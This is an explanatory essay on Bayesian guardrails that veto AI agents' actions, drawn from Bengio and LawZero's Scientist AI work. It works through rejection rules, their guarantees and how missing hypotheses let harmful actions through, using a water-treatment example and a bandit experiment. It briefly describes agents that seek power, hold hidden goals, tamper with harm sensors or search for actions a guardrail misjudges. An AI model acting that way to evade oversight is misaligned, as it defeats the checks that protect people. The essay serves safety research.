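# Missing hypotheses in Bayesian AI safety guardrails

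## What a Bayesian guardrail is and how it can miss a danger

A Bayesian guardrail is a safety check on an AI agent, which is an AI system that takes actions to achieve a goal. Before each action, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and it blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The estimate is "Bayesian" because it combines many hypotheses. A *hypothesis* is a complete or partial account of how the world works that assigns probabilities to observations and to harm. Nobody knows which hypothesis is correct, so the guardrail gives more weight to those that are simpler and fit the evidence better. It can use only the hypotheses it has, so if the one that predicts disaster is missing, the estimate comes out low and the guardrail allows the action.

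### The Scientist AI proposal

The best-known version of the idea comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he launched in June 2025 to develop it. Booth (2025) covered the launch in *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*. LawZero started with $40 million in philanthropic funding, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

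*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that two standard methods of training AI can produce systems with goals nobody intended. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for bringing about certain outcomes, and a capable system may learn to protect itself or gather power because doing so helps achieve almost any outcome. Training on human text can give a system human drives as well as human knowledge. The paper therefore divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the range of actions open to a system), and proposes a Scientist AI that would keep the intelligence but have no goals. It would also have almost no affordances, because it could only output a probability.

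In the 2025 design, a world model generates hypotheses that explain the data (Bengio and his co-authors call them "theories"), and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. Most text records what somebody claimed, and the claim may be false. The training data therefore present it as "someone wrote X", and the system has to assign a probability to "X is true". In a toy example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is a probability of 0.05. A language model also computes probabilities internally, but they are for which words come next.

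Such a predictor can be used to veto an agent's actions without acting itself. When the agent proposes an action, the predictor estimates the probability of harm, and ordinary software blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a preset rejection threshold, written C. The same check can apply to the predictor's own answers. LawZero gives the example of a user asking whether certain steps would yield at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor gives the steps a 55% chance of working, then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm. It also estimates how likely the same harm would be if it released nothing, because only the added risk counts against the answer. In this example the added risk is far above the threshold, so the software withholds the answer.

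Much of this is still a design. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the fullest recent statement of it in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They specify requirements for the step that separates claims from facts, but not a finished algorithm. For the short term, the 2025 proposal suggests fine-tuning existing language models to act as guardrails, with weaker assurances. *AI Safety* (2026) places the predictor within a wider set of overlapping checks, including independent verification and operational controls. That seems right, given how much the predictor could get wrong.

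### Hypotheses and their weights

Take a hypothesis T and some data D. The *prior*, P(T), is the weight T has before anyone looks at the data. The *likelihood*, P(D | T), is the probability that T assigned to the data that in fact turned up. The *posterior*, P(T | D), is the weight of T afterwards, and Bayes' rule makes it proportional to the product of the other two:

P(T | D) ∝ P(T) × P(D | T)

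Dividing each product by the sum of the products over all hypotheses turns them into probabilities that add up to one.

In the Scientist AI proposal, the prior favours simplicity by falling exponentially with the number of bits needed to write a hypothesis down. Ten extra bits cut it by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. When two hypotheses have the same likelihood, the ratio of their posteriors equals the ratio of their priors. The more complicated one therefore has less weight, but further data that both predict equally well will never reduce that weight to zero. How much weight it has depends on the language used to write hypotheses down, since an idea that is short in one notation may be long in another. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of language open.

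Several hypotheses often fit the data equally well. Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, gives the example of causal models, which describe how variables influence one another. Even infinite passive observation can leave several causal models consistent with the data, and those models may disagree about what happens when someone intervenes, as an agent does when it acts. Ordinary training methods tend to settle on one explanation because their objective doesn't reward keeping the others. If that explanation wrongly predicts no harm, the system will be confident in the mistaken prediction.

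The Bayesian remedy is to keep all the plausible explanations and average over them. The *posterior predictive harm* of an action is the probability that it causes harm, averaged over the hypotheses, with each weighted by its posterior. If two explanations are equally probable, and one predicts certain harm while the other rules it out, the average is one half, which is a much better basis for a decision than either explanation alone.

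### Why the guardrail has to sample

Nobody can compute that average exactly for rich hypotheses. A hundred bits is only about a dozen characters of text, yet there are 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰, strings of that length, and serious theories are far longer. Computing prior times likelihood may be feasible for a single hypothesis, but summing over all of them is not. A practical guardrail instead samples a limited number of hypotheses, roughly in proportion to their posterior probabilities, and averages their harm probabilities.

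To draw them well, it has to find where the posterior weight lies. Bengio and colleagues picture the space of hypotheses as a landscape in which altitude stands for probability. Good hypotheses form mountains. Each mountain is a *mode*, meaning a hypothesis or a cluster of similar ones with its own concentration of posterior weight. The explorer can barely see and carries only an altimeter. She can read the height of the spot she stands on and use the terrain she has already covered to guess where other mountains might be. She can't be sure she has found them all unless she visits every spot on the map.

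The older way to explore the hypotheses is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that move from one hypothesis to another in small random steps. These methods can be slow and inaccurate, partly because small steps seldom lead from one group of probable hypotheses to another. Bengio and his co-authors prefer an *amortized sampler*, a neural network that learns in advance to draw hypotheses roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. The slow searching then happens during training, so the guardrail can answer quickly while the agent waits.

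Their work repeatedly uses a sampler called the *generative flow network*, or GFlowNet, which builds an object step by step and learns to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to a reward. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced it in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021). A leading use was molecule design, where designers want a varied batch of good molecules but ordinary reward maximisation tends to converge on a single best one. The network assigns a quantity of "flow" to every construction step, and training pushes the flow into each partly built object to equal the flow out of it. *GFlowState* (2026) explains in its primer that once the flows balance everywhere, finished objects appear in proportion to their reward. Tristan Deleu and colleagues applied the method to hypotheses in *Bayesian Structure Learning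 with Generative Flow Networks* (2022). Their objects are causal graphs, and the network starts from variables with no arrows between them, adds one arrow at a time, and never adds an arrow that would close a loop. They set the reward to prior times likelihood, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to the posterior, so a perfectly trained network would sample from the posterior without computing the enormous sum.

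That claim depends heavily on perfect training, and even the reward is hard to obtain in most settings. *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (2023) notes that one can evaluate the required likelihood efficiently only for limited classes of models. Bengio and colleagues concede that researchers have so far tried these methods only on short hypotheses within particular domains and have yet to show that they scale. The 2026 version of the design also relies on sampling. A component called the Explainer proposes statements that might bear on a question, and the predictor can average over a small set of them. That average omits any statement the Explainer never proposes.

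### The committee and the member nobody invited

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains the reasoning behind the guardrail with an imaginary committee of wise people. Each member has a theory about the world, and all the theories fit the available data equally well. One member's theory is correct, but nobody knows whose. When someone proposes an action, every member states the probability that it will cause harm.

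Averaging the members' answers gives each one equal weight. This works well if most members agree with the correct one, but if the correct member is in the minority, many low estimates can outweigh an accurate warning. A committee that wants a guarantee can instead act on the highest estimate any member gives. Because the correct member is on the committee, the true probability of harm cannot exceed that estimate. Real hypotheses are not equally credible, so the formal version uses the posterior to decide which pessimistic hypotheses count.

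Averaging over hypotheses and taking the worst case among them both depend on the true hypothesis being in the set. Bengio and colleagues state that their bounds hold only if the true hypothesis has a prior above zero. If it is missing, the average is taken over mistaken hypotheses, and the worst case is only the worst outcome that any of them predicts. A more cautious rule therefore helps little when no hypothesis in the set accounts for the danger. The guardrail might still catch a harmful action by luck, since a mistaken hypothesis can predict harm from the same action for an unrelated reason, but it is hard to base a safety case on that.

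In his essay on cautious Scientist AI, Bengio argues that if the correct hypothesis predicts harm, then at least one plausible hypothesis does, so an action is safe when no plausible hypothesis predicts harm from it. The argument is valid, but using it requires a search that covers all the plausible hypotheses, which is why he calls missing modes "the really serious danger". A spurious hypothesis worries him much less, because at worst it makes the guardrail block something harmless.

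The formal results of 2026 do not solve this problem. Bengio and colleagues bound the probability that training produces a predictor whose errors line up in a harmful pattern, as they would if it had acquired hidden goals of its own. Their argument excludes harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and they treat it as a separate question whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards at all. LawZero also presented the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and does not cover one-off honest mistakes. A predictor that lacks a hypothesis can make such a mistake and let a harmful action through, even if it has no hidden goals.

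### A water-treatment plant

An invented example shows how much a guardrail's decision can depend on one hypothesis. An AI agent at a water-treatment plant proposes a configuration change. The guardrail blocks any action whose estimated probability of harm is above the rejection threshold, C = 0.01. Four hypotheses about the plant, T1 to T4, share all the posterior weight. Under T4, the pumps that add chemicals to the water use the setting the agent wants to change, and changing it would very probably cause harm.

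| Hypothesis | Posterior | Probability of harm from the change | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| T2 | 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| T3 | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.0006 |
| T4 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.0270 |

T4 fits all the past logs exactly as well as T1. Its posterior is twenty times smaller only because T4 is more complicated and so had a lower prior. If the prior halves with every extra bit of complexity, a factor of twenty corresponds to a little over four bits, which is a very small difference. More logs that the two hypotheses predict equally well would leave the odds at twenty to one. Trying out the change would quickly separate T1 from T4, but the guardrail has to decide whether to allow that change in the first place.

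With all four hypotheses present, the posterior predictive harm is 0.0287, nearly three times C, so the guardrail blocks the change. T4 holds 3% of the weight but supplies about 94% of the estimate because it predicts a high probability of harm. T4 is probably false, however, and in that case the plant has given up a change that would almost certainly have done no harm.

If T4 is missing, the weights of the other three scale up to sum to one, and the average drops to about 0.0018, less than a fifth of C. The guardrail approves the change. It would do the same if it used the most pessimistic remaining hypothesis, because T3's 0.005 is still below C. If the dosing pumps do use that setting, the probability of harm is 0.90. T4 might be absent because the prior gave it no weight or because the sampler never produced it. An engineer reading the guardrail's output would see 0.0018 in both cases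 and have no reason to suspect a problem.

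## Stating the rejection rule and what it guarantees

At the water-treatment plant, the guardrail averaged the harm estimates of four hypotheses and compared the result with C. Bengio and colleagues compare averaging with two other rules in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, published at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. For the other two rules, they prove that, under certain conditions, the true probability of harm is no higher than the number the guardrail compares with C. Both proofs assume *realizability*, meaning that the true hypothesis is on the list with a prior above zero.

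### Three rules for one decision

The *averaging rule* rejects an action when its posterior predictive harm is above C.

The *maximiser rule* multiplies each hypothesis's posterior by the harm probability it gives for the action, then picks the hypothesis with the largest product. The rule rejects the action if that hypothesis's harm probability, not the product, is above C. At the plant, T4 has by far the largest product, 0.027, so the guardrail compares T4's harm probability of 0.90 with C.

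The *worst-case rule* first builds a *credible set* of fairly probable hypotheses. It ranks the hypotheses from most to least probable and keeps a running total of their posteriors. A hypothesis enters the set if its own posterior is at least a fraction α of the running total up to and including itself. The guardrail rejects the action if any hypothesis in the set gives a harm probability above C. A small α admits improbable hypotheses, which makes the guardrail more cautious. At α = 1, the set contains only the most probable hypothesis.

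The running totals at the plant are 0.60, 0.85, 0.97 and 1.00. T4 comes last with a posterior of 0.03, so it enters the set only if α is 0.03 or less.

| Rule | Number compared with C = 0.01 | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.0287 | Reject |
| Maximiser | 0.90 (from T4) | Reject |
| Worst case, α = 0.02 | 0.90 (from T4) | Reject |
| Worst case, α = 0.05 | 0.005 (from T3) | Accept |

At α = 0.05, the worst-case rule accepts a change that plain averaging rejects, even though it is meant to be cautious. It excludes T4, whereas the average still gives 3% weight to T4's very high estimate. But if T4's posterior were 0.005 and the other three kept their proportions, the average would drop to about 0.006 and the averaging rule would accept, while a worst-case rule with α = 0.003 would still include T4 and reject.

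The maximiser rule can also miss a warning. Suppose one hypothesis has a posterior of 0.99 and a harm probability of 0.009, and another has a posterior of 0.01 and a harm probability of 0.5. The products are about 0.0089 and 0.005, so the guardrail picks the first hypothesis and accepts the action based on its harm probability of 0.009, although the average is about 0.014. So none of the three rules is always the most cautious, even when no hypothesis is missing.

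### What independent data can guarantee

The guarantee for the maximiser rule (Proposition 3.3) assumes that the observations are independent and identically distributed (*i.i.d.*), so they all come from the same distribution and none affects another. Under that assumption, the true hypothesis eventually has a higher posterior probability than any other hypothesis.

To see why, suppose an alarm sounds on 10% of days, but the probability is 20% under a rival hypothesis. Each day multiplies the odds in favour of the true hypothesis by the probability of what happened under that hypothesis, divided by its probability under the rival. A day with an alarm halves the odds, because 0.1/0.2 is one half. A quiet day multiplies them by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Quiet days are nine times as common, so the natural logarithm of the odds rises by about 0.037 a day on average. If the odds start at twenty to one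 against the true hypothesis, they reach even odds after about 82 days at this average rate.

The average daily gain is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two distributions, which is positive whenever they differ. Bengio and colleagues extend the argument to an infinite but countable list of rivals, using a theorem that J. L. Doob published in 1949. The theorem assumes that the true hypothesis is drawn at random from the prior. Under that assumption, the posterior converges on the truth, except in cases whose total probability is zero. Those exceptions cannot include a hypothesis with a positive prior, so the result holds for every such hypothesis (Proposition 3.1). From some point on, the true hypothesis always has the highest posterior.

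After that point, the safety bound takes two lines. Write T* for the true hypothesis, M for the maximiser, and h(T) for the harm probability that T gives for the action:

P(M | D) × h(M) ≥ P(T* | D) × h(T*), because M has the largest product.

P(T* | D) × h(M) ≥ P(M | D) × h(M), because T* has the largest posterior.

Together they give h(M) ≥ h(T*). If the maximiser's harm probability is below C, the true one is as well.

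Nobody knows when that point arrives, because the theorem guarantees only that it exists. A convergence rate requires further assumptions about the hypotheses. Before that point, the rule can fail. In the example with posteriors of 0.99 and 0.01, if the less probable hypothesis were true, the rule would accept an action with a 50% chance of harm.

The theorem also requires all the hypotheses to be distinct distributions over the data, and the water-treatment example violates this condition. T1 and T4 give the same distribution over the logs, so the divergence between them is zero. The maximiser rule still rejects the change, but only because T4's harm probability is so high. The condition is a serious restriction for a guardrail, because the dangerous action is often one that nobody has tried, so past data don't cover it.

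### Keeping the truth in the credible set

An agent's data are seldom i.i.d., because its actions influence what it observes next and it changes its behaviour as it learns. The posterior might then never settle on the truth. The worst-case rule needs only the weaker condition that the truth's posterior is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proved a result of this kind for an agent that imitates a demonstrator, showing that the demonstrator's true policy probably stays among the agent's top candidates throughout. Bengio and colleagues adapt the result to harm.

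The proof follows the quantity W = 1 / P(truth | data), which grows as the truth's posterior shrinks. By Bayes' rule, a new observation z changes it like this:

new W = old W × (average probability of z) / (true probability of z)

The average here runs over all the hypotheses, weighted by their current posteriors. The expected value of the new W is the sum, over every possible z, of the new W times the true probability of z. The true probabilities cancel, leaving the old W times a sum of average probabilities. That sum cannot exceed one, so W does not rise on average.

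For example, suppose the probability of an alarm is 0.5 under the true hypothesis and 0.9 under the only rival hypothesis, and each hypothesis has a posterior of 0.5. W starts at 2. If the alarm sounds, the true hypothesis's posterior falls to 0.25/0.70, or about 0.36, and W rises to 2.8. If the alarm does not sound, the posterior rises to 0.25/0.30, or about 0.83, and W falls to 1.2. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the expected value of W after the observation is still 2.

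Mathematicians call a quantity that never rises on average a *supermartingale*. Jean Ville showed in 1939 that a non-negative supermartingale has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare W to a share price. If a share had more than a 10% chance of rising tenfold, an investor could profit on average by buying it and waiting for the rise, which is impossible if the price never rises on average.

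Now set k = 1/δ, where δ is the chance of failure the builder will accept. With probability at least 1 − δ, the truth's posterior never falls below δ times its prior (Proposition 4.2). Any hypothesis with a posterior of at least α belongs to the credible set, because the running total is never more than one. The truth therefore stays in the set throughout, with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

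α < δ × P(truth)

where P(truth) is the prior of the true hypothesis (Proposition 4.4). While it stays in the set, the highest harm estimate there is at least as high as the true harm probability (Proposition 4.5).

Suppose T4 is true and had a prior of 0.03, as it would if all four hypotheses fitted the logs equally well. With δ = 0.1, the guarantee holds only if α is below 0.003. A guardrail with α = 0.02 also rejects the configuration change, but without the guarantee. A run of misleading observations could push T4's posterior below 0.02 and out of the set, and the guardrail would then allow the next dangerous change.

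A single δ covers the whole run, however long it lasts. It also covers every action the agent might propose at each step, because whether the truth is in the set doesn't depend on the action. This matters if the agent can search for actions that the guardrail misjudges. If the posterior is exact and the truth is in the set, the search will fail. It might succeed against a learned approximation of the posterior, and Bengio and colleagues list loopholes in the risk estimator among their open problems.

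The bound on the truth's posterior is also close to the best possible in general. Bengio and colleagues construct a case with two hypotheses that disagree only about the first observation. The true hypothesis gives one possible outcome probability δ, and its rival gives that outcome probability one. With δ = 0.1 and a prior of 0.03 for the truth, there is a 10% chance that this outcome occurs and cuts the truth's posterior to about 0.0031. Later observations never change that posterior, because the two hypotheses agree about all of them.

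### The price of the guarantee

Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound that does not require a credible set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true harm probability is at most the largest product of a hypothesis's posterior and its harm probability, divided by δ × P(truth) (Proposition 4.3). At the plant this bound is 0.027/0.003 = 9, which is useless because a probability can never exceed one.

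The average harm is at least as large as the largest product, so the same division gives averaging an equally weak guarantee. To guarantee a true harm probability of at most 0.01, the builder would have to reject any action with an average above 0.00003. T1 alone contributes 0.0006 to the average for the configuration change, so the plant could hardly change anything. The justification for averaging is instead that, if the prior reflects how often hypotheses of each kind turn out to be true, the average is the right probability of harm given the guardrail's information. Even then, the average can be far below the probability of harm under the true hypothesis.

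The worst-case rule avoids dividing by a tiny number, but it needs a tiny α instead. The condition on α depends on the prior of the true hypothesis, which nobody knows and data can't reveal, so a builder has to assume a lower limit for it. This may be reasonable for four hypotheses at a plant. The Scientist AI proposal uses much richer hypotheses, and the prior halves with every extra bit, so a true hypothesis that takes 100 bits to write down would have a prior of around 2⁻¹⁰⁰. With δ = 0.1, α would have to be below about 10⁻³¹. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a much larger α would keep the true hypothesis in the set if the data strongly favour it. But the assurance would then depend on a belief about the data rather than on the theorem.

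*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum commentary on the harm bound, asks whether one can enforce the assumptions behind a guarantee independently, or whether enforcing them presupposes what the guarantee was meant to establish. The choice of α seems to me an instance of this problem.

A small α also makes the guardrail more likely to block harmless actions. With α = 0.003, one hypothesis with 0.3% of the posterior is enough to block an action. The credible set is finite for any α above zero, because each new member must multiply the running total by at least 1/(1 − α). If the top hypothesis has a posterior of 0.60 and α = 0.003, the set can have about 170 members, and a false alarm from any of them stops the agent. Bengio and colleagues warn that some simple hypotheses may fit even an arbitrarily large dataset and still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest that a mentor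 who demonstrates safe behaviour might limit the damage, but they don't yet have a bound on that damage. They also note that approximating the credible set is much harder than approximating the posterior.

The worst-case rule has one attractive use, when somebody has to measure the harm. Suppose a sensor at the plant records whether the water is safe. One hypothesis defines harm as unsafe water, and another defines it as an unsafe reading. While the sensor works, the two make the same predictions and their odds stay at the prior odds, so a small enough α probably keeps both in the set. If the unsafe-water hypothesis also counts tampering with the sensor as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering. Once the sensor has failed, its readings favour the unsafe-reading hypothesis, and the protection may weaken quickly.

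### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tried the rules on a *bandit*, a standard test problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among levers, or arms, with unknown rewards. Theirs has 10 arms, each with 10 features that the agent can see, and each feature is 0 or 1. A hidden vector of ten 0s and 1s determines which features count toward the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that count, and random noise shifts each reward. Each of the 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible hidden vectors is a hypothesis. The agent starts with equal weight on all of them and updates the weights after every reward.

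The bandit explodes and ends the episode if a reward exceeds a fixed limit, which the experimenters set at about the average reward expected from the best arm. The arms with the highest average rewards are therefore also the most dangerous, much as profit can conflict with safety in the real world. An episode lasts at most 25 steps. The agent cannot choose arms that the guardrail rejects, and the episode ends if the guardrail rejects them all.

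The experiment compared the three rules with a "cheating" guardrail that knows the hidden vector and so uses the true harm probability. Over 10,000 episodes, the results depended heavily on C and α:

- The cheating guardrail had almost no deaths (explosions) when C was small, but many at C = 0.1. Perfect knowledge doesn't help if the threshold is too generous. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of harm, has about a 93% chance of dying.
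- The averaging rule had no deaths at small C and frequent deaths at larger C, and it generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.
- The worst-case rule with α near 1 rejected few actions, so deaths were frequent. The extra risk brought extra reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1 early deaths began to cancel the gain.
- With α near 0, the worst-case rule rejected almost everything, even at larger C. Deaths and rewards were both low.
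- The maximiser rule was about as conservative as the worst-case rule with a low α, although the bandit satisfies neither the i.i.d. condition nor the requirement that all hypotheses be distinct.

For intermediate values of α, the worst-case rule performed much like averaging, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, and sometimes the reverse. On this evidence, a builder with an exact posterior has no clear practical reason to prefer the worst-case rule.

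A further test measured how often the worst-case estimate was at least as high as the true harm probability when the agent chose arms at random, with no guardrail and no explosions. The theory guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − α/P(truth). The truth's prior here is 1/1,024, so the guarantee gives no information for any α above about 0.001. At larger values of α, the actual frequency was well above the guaranteed minimum, but a large α usually led to an underestimate for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5. The high overall frequency came from less dangerous actions, where an underestimate would have mattered less. Anyone assessing a guardrail should therefore ask for its error rate on dangerous actions separately.

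The bandit experiment does not test for missed modes. A computer can list 1,024 vectors and calculate every posterior exactly, and the true vector was always on the list with the same prior as the rest. Bengio's summary of the work, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, describes these as toy settings that permit exact calculation and adds that a learned estimator can approach the true posterior with enough computing power, without unlimited data. That is encouraging about the long run, but a real guardrail will have limited computing power and a sampler that may have skipped part of the posterior, and the experiment included neither condition.

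### The 2026 rule

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* replaces the fixed threshold with a comparison like the one in LawZero's toxin example, between the probabilities of harm if the system releases an answer and if it withholds it. Bengio and colleagues convert both probabilities to *log-odds*, ln(p / (1 − p)), and withhold the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set margin. They call the margin α, but it is unrelated to the α of the credible set, so m is a safer name:

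withhold if log-odds(harm if released) − log-odds(harm if withheld) ≥ m

The same rule works for an action if the system has a safe default. At the plant, the default is to leave the configuration alone. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.001 under this default and 0.0287 under the change. The log-odds are about −6.9 and −3.5, so the excess is about 3.4, which means the change multiplies the odds of harm by about 30. The guardrail blocks the change if m is 3.4 or less. With this default, m = 2.3 gives almost the same cutoff as C = 0.01.

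The two rules give different results when the default is risky. If leaving the configuration alone had a 0.02 probability of harm, the excess would be only about 0.4. A fixed threshold of 0.01 would still block the change, although blocking it would leave the plant with most of the risk. The comparison suits this case better, but it could also approve a dangerous action because inaction is nearly as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues restrict their analysis to settings where withholding is the conservative option. They say that in other settings the threshold needs separate analysis and an agent needs a cautious fallback action.

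The new rule has no credible set. Both of its probabilities approximate posterior averages, so it is closer to the averaging rule than to the worst-case rule, and the 2025 guarantee does not carry over to it. Its caution comes from m, which the designers are supposed to set low enough to allow for errors in the estimates. This may be hard, because small errors in probabilities near zero change the log-odds a lot. If the predictor put the default's harm probability at 0.003 instead of 0.001, the excess at the plant would drop from 3.4 to just under 2.3, and a guardrail with m = 2.3 would approve the change. Overestimating the danger of doing nothing can therefore be as harmful as underestimating the danger of acting.

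Like C, the margin m applies to one decision at a time, and many acceptable risks can add up. If every change at the plant had a harm probability of 0.01, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred independent changes caused harm. The 2026 paper therefore sets a separate limit, A_safe, on how much the whole sequence of releases may raise the log-odds of harm compared with releasing nothing. Satisfying m at every step does not ensure that the sequence stays within A_safe. Bengio and colleagues treat staying within A_safe as a further condition that somebody must check or assume for each deployment. For a deployment of limited length, they suggest dividing the allowance among the releases or keeping a running risk budget, but leave the details to future work.

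## Telling a hypothesis missing from the prior from one missed by the sampler

A guardrail at the water-treatment plant can lack T4, the hypothesis that the dosing pumps use the setting, because its prior rules T4 out before it sees any data or because its sampler misses T4 later. In both cases, its estimate for the configuration change drops to 0.0018. The builder needs to know which happened because more training might recover T4 if the sampler missed it, but not if the prior rules it out.

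### Four ways to lose a hypothesis

The language may be unable to express T4, however long a hypothesis is allowed to be. For example, hypotheses about the plant might mention alarms, flow rates and network settings but have no variable for which pump reads which setting.

The prior may give T4 no weight. For example, a designer might exclude every link between the control network and the dosing pumps because the plant's drawings show none. T4's probability then stays at zero whatever the data. Data can raise a tiny nonzero probability, but only if T4 predicts those data better than its rivals do.

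The credible set may exclude the hypothesis. This can happen only under the worst-case rule, and it happened to T4 at α = 0.05. T4 still has its correct posterior of 0.03, and a lower α would bring it back into the set, but the guardrail would then have to evaluate more hypotheses.

A hypothesis may also be missing because the sampler never produces it, even though its posterior probability is substantial. Extra computing power can help if training uses it to explore new regions, but it won't help much if training only refines the regions that the sampler already covers.

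| Why the hypothesis is absent | Would more data restore it? | Would more compute? | Would a richer language? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The language cannot express it | No | No | Yes, if the prior then gives it weight |
| Its prior is zero | No | No | No, someone has to change the prior |
| Its prior is tiny | Only if it predicts the data better than its rivals | No, though compute may help to find it | Sometimes, by shortening its description |
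| Its posterior is below the credible-set cut-off | Only if it predicts the data better than its rivals | Only by making a smaller α affordable | Sometimes, by shortening its description |
| The sampler never produces it | Not reliably | Often, if the compute goes into exploration | No, and the search space grows |

A richer language can raise the prior of a hypothesis that the old language could already express, because the prior depends on length. If a new term shortens T4 by ten bits and leaves its rivals unchanged, T4's prior rises about a thousandfold relative to theirs. New vocabulary can also lower the relative prior of another dangerous hypothesis that it doesn't shorten.

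An engineer who has already thought of T4 can check whether it is missing from the prior or was missed by the sampler. She tries to write T4 in the guardrail's language, looks up its prior, and multiplies that by the likelihood. If the product is one twentieth of T1's, as it should be at the plant, T4 should make up 3% of the draws. The chance of not seeing it in 1,000 independent draws from the true posterior would be about 6 in 100 trillion, so the sampler must be at fault. This test works only for hypotheses that somebody has already thought of.

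### What the posterior does without the truth

When the true hypothesis is on the list, enough i.i.d. data will identify it. A model is *misspecified* when the truth is not on the list. Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) shows that, under certain conditions, the posterior of a misspecified model concentrates on a set of hypotheses that he called the asymptotic carrier. The set can contain more than one hypothesis, and the posterior may never settle down within it. Kleijn and van der Vaart's *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006) gives conditions under which the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence, also called *relative entropy*, is the quantity that gave the average daily gain in log-odds in the alarm example.

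Bengio and colleagues remark that a result similar to their i.i.d. theorem holds when the truth is missing from the prior. The combined posterior of the hypotheses with the smallest relative entropy then tends to one. That can still leave the guardrail without a stable answer. Their example has a fair coin and only two hypotheses, which give heads a probability of p and 1 − p. If p is 0.6, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.6 hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about ten, which gives odds of about 58 to one in favour of one hypothesis or the other. After 10,000 tosses, a typical difference of 100 gives odds of around 4 × 10¹⁷ to one. The posterior then puts nearly all its weight on one hypothesis, although both are wrong by the same amount, and if the tosses continue forever it will switch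 between them infinitely often.

Predictions can also stay poor when the truth has a pattern that no hypothesis captures. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, a forum introduction to the subject, considers a predictor that treats every sequence as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. If heads and tails alternate, the predicted probability of heads tends to one half, which is a tolerable approximation. If the sequence is instead one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, ten of the first 15 tosses are tails, so the predictor gives tails a probability of about 0.65 just before a run of 16 heads. The same mistake recurs at the end of every run, and each time it takes longer to correct.

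Guardrails have a further problem even when the posterior settles and predicts the ordinary data well. Relative entropy measures how well a hypothesis fits the observations the system receives, not how well it predicts the result of an action nobody has taken.

Suppose alarms at the plant really sound on 10% of days, and the configuration change really has a 0.90 probability of causing harm. The guardrail has only two hypotheses, both wrong and equally probable at the start:

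| | Probability of an alarm each day | Probability of harm from the change |
|---|---|---|
| Truth (not on the list) | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Hypothesis A | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| Hypothesis B | 0.15 | 0.90 |

The relative entropy is about 0.0005 a day for A and 0.0109 for B, so the log-odds move towards A by about 0.0104 a day on average. After a year at that rate, the odds are 44 to one in favour of A. B still has about 2% of the posterior, the average harm is about 0.021, and the guardrail correctly blocks the change. After a second year of accurate data, the odds are about 1,900 to one, the average harm has fallen to about 0.0015, and the guardrail wrongly approves the change.

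A worst-case rule with α = 0.003 would also approve it, because B's posterior after two years is about 0.0005. B was exactly right about the danger but lost its weight because it was slightly wrong about the alarms. No data on alarms could have corrected this, because A describes the alarms better.

### When even the best approximation loses

In that example, the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis closest to the truth, but it doesn't always do so. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014; shorter journal version, 2017) reports a failure in ordinary regression, where the task is to predict a number Y from a number X.

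In the experiment, a fair coin determined how each data point was generated. On heads, X was a random number between −1 and 1, and Y was zero plus some noise. On tails, both X and Y were zero. The candidate models were polynomial curves of increasing degree, all with the same amount of noise at every value of X. None of these models was correct, because half the points had no noise. The flat line Y = 0 was still the best available curve, both in relative entropy and for predicting Y, and the simplest model, which contained it, had substantial prior probability.

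As the data accumulated, the posterior moved towards increasingly complex curves that predicted badly. The noiseless points caused this, even though they lay exactly on the correct line. When the experimenters left them out, standard Bayesian inference performed very well.

This happens because a posterior average can behave differently from every hypothesis in it. Many wiggly curves can agree near X = 0 and disagree elsewhere, so their average is narrow where the data have no noise and wide where the data are noisy. No single curve with constant noise can match that pattern. The average therefore gives the observed data a higher probability than the flat line does, so Bayesian updating favors it even though its predictions of Y are worse. Grünwald and van Ommen call this *hypercompression*. It also limits the remark by Bengio and colleagues about the closest hypotheses, which follows from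 the law of large numbers for a finite list. Larger classes need further conditions because many poor hypotheses can together hold most of the weight.

Their remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power η, called the *learning rate*:

P(T | D) ∝ P(T) × P(D | T)^η

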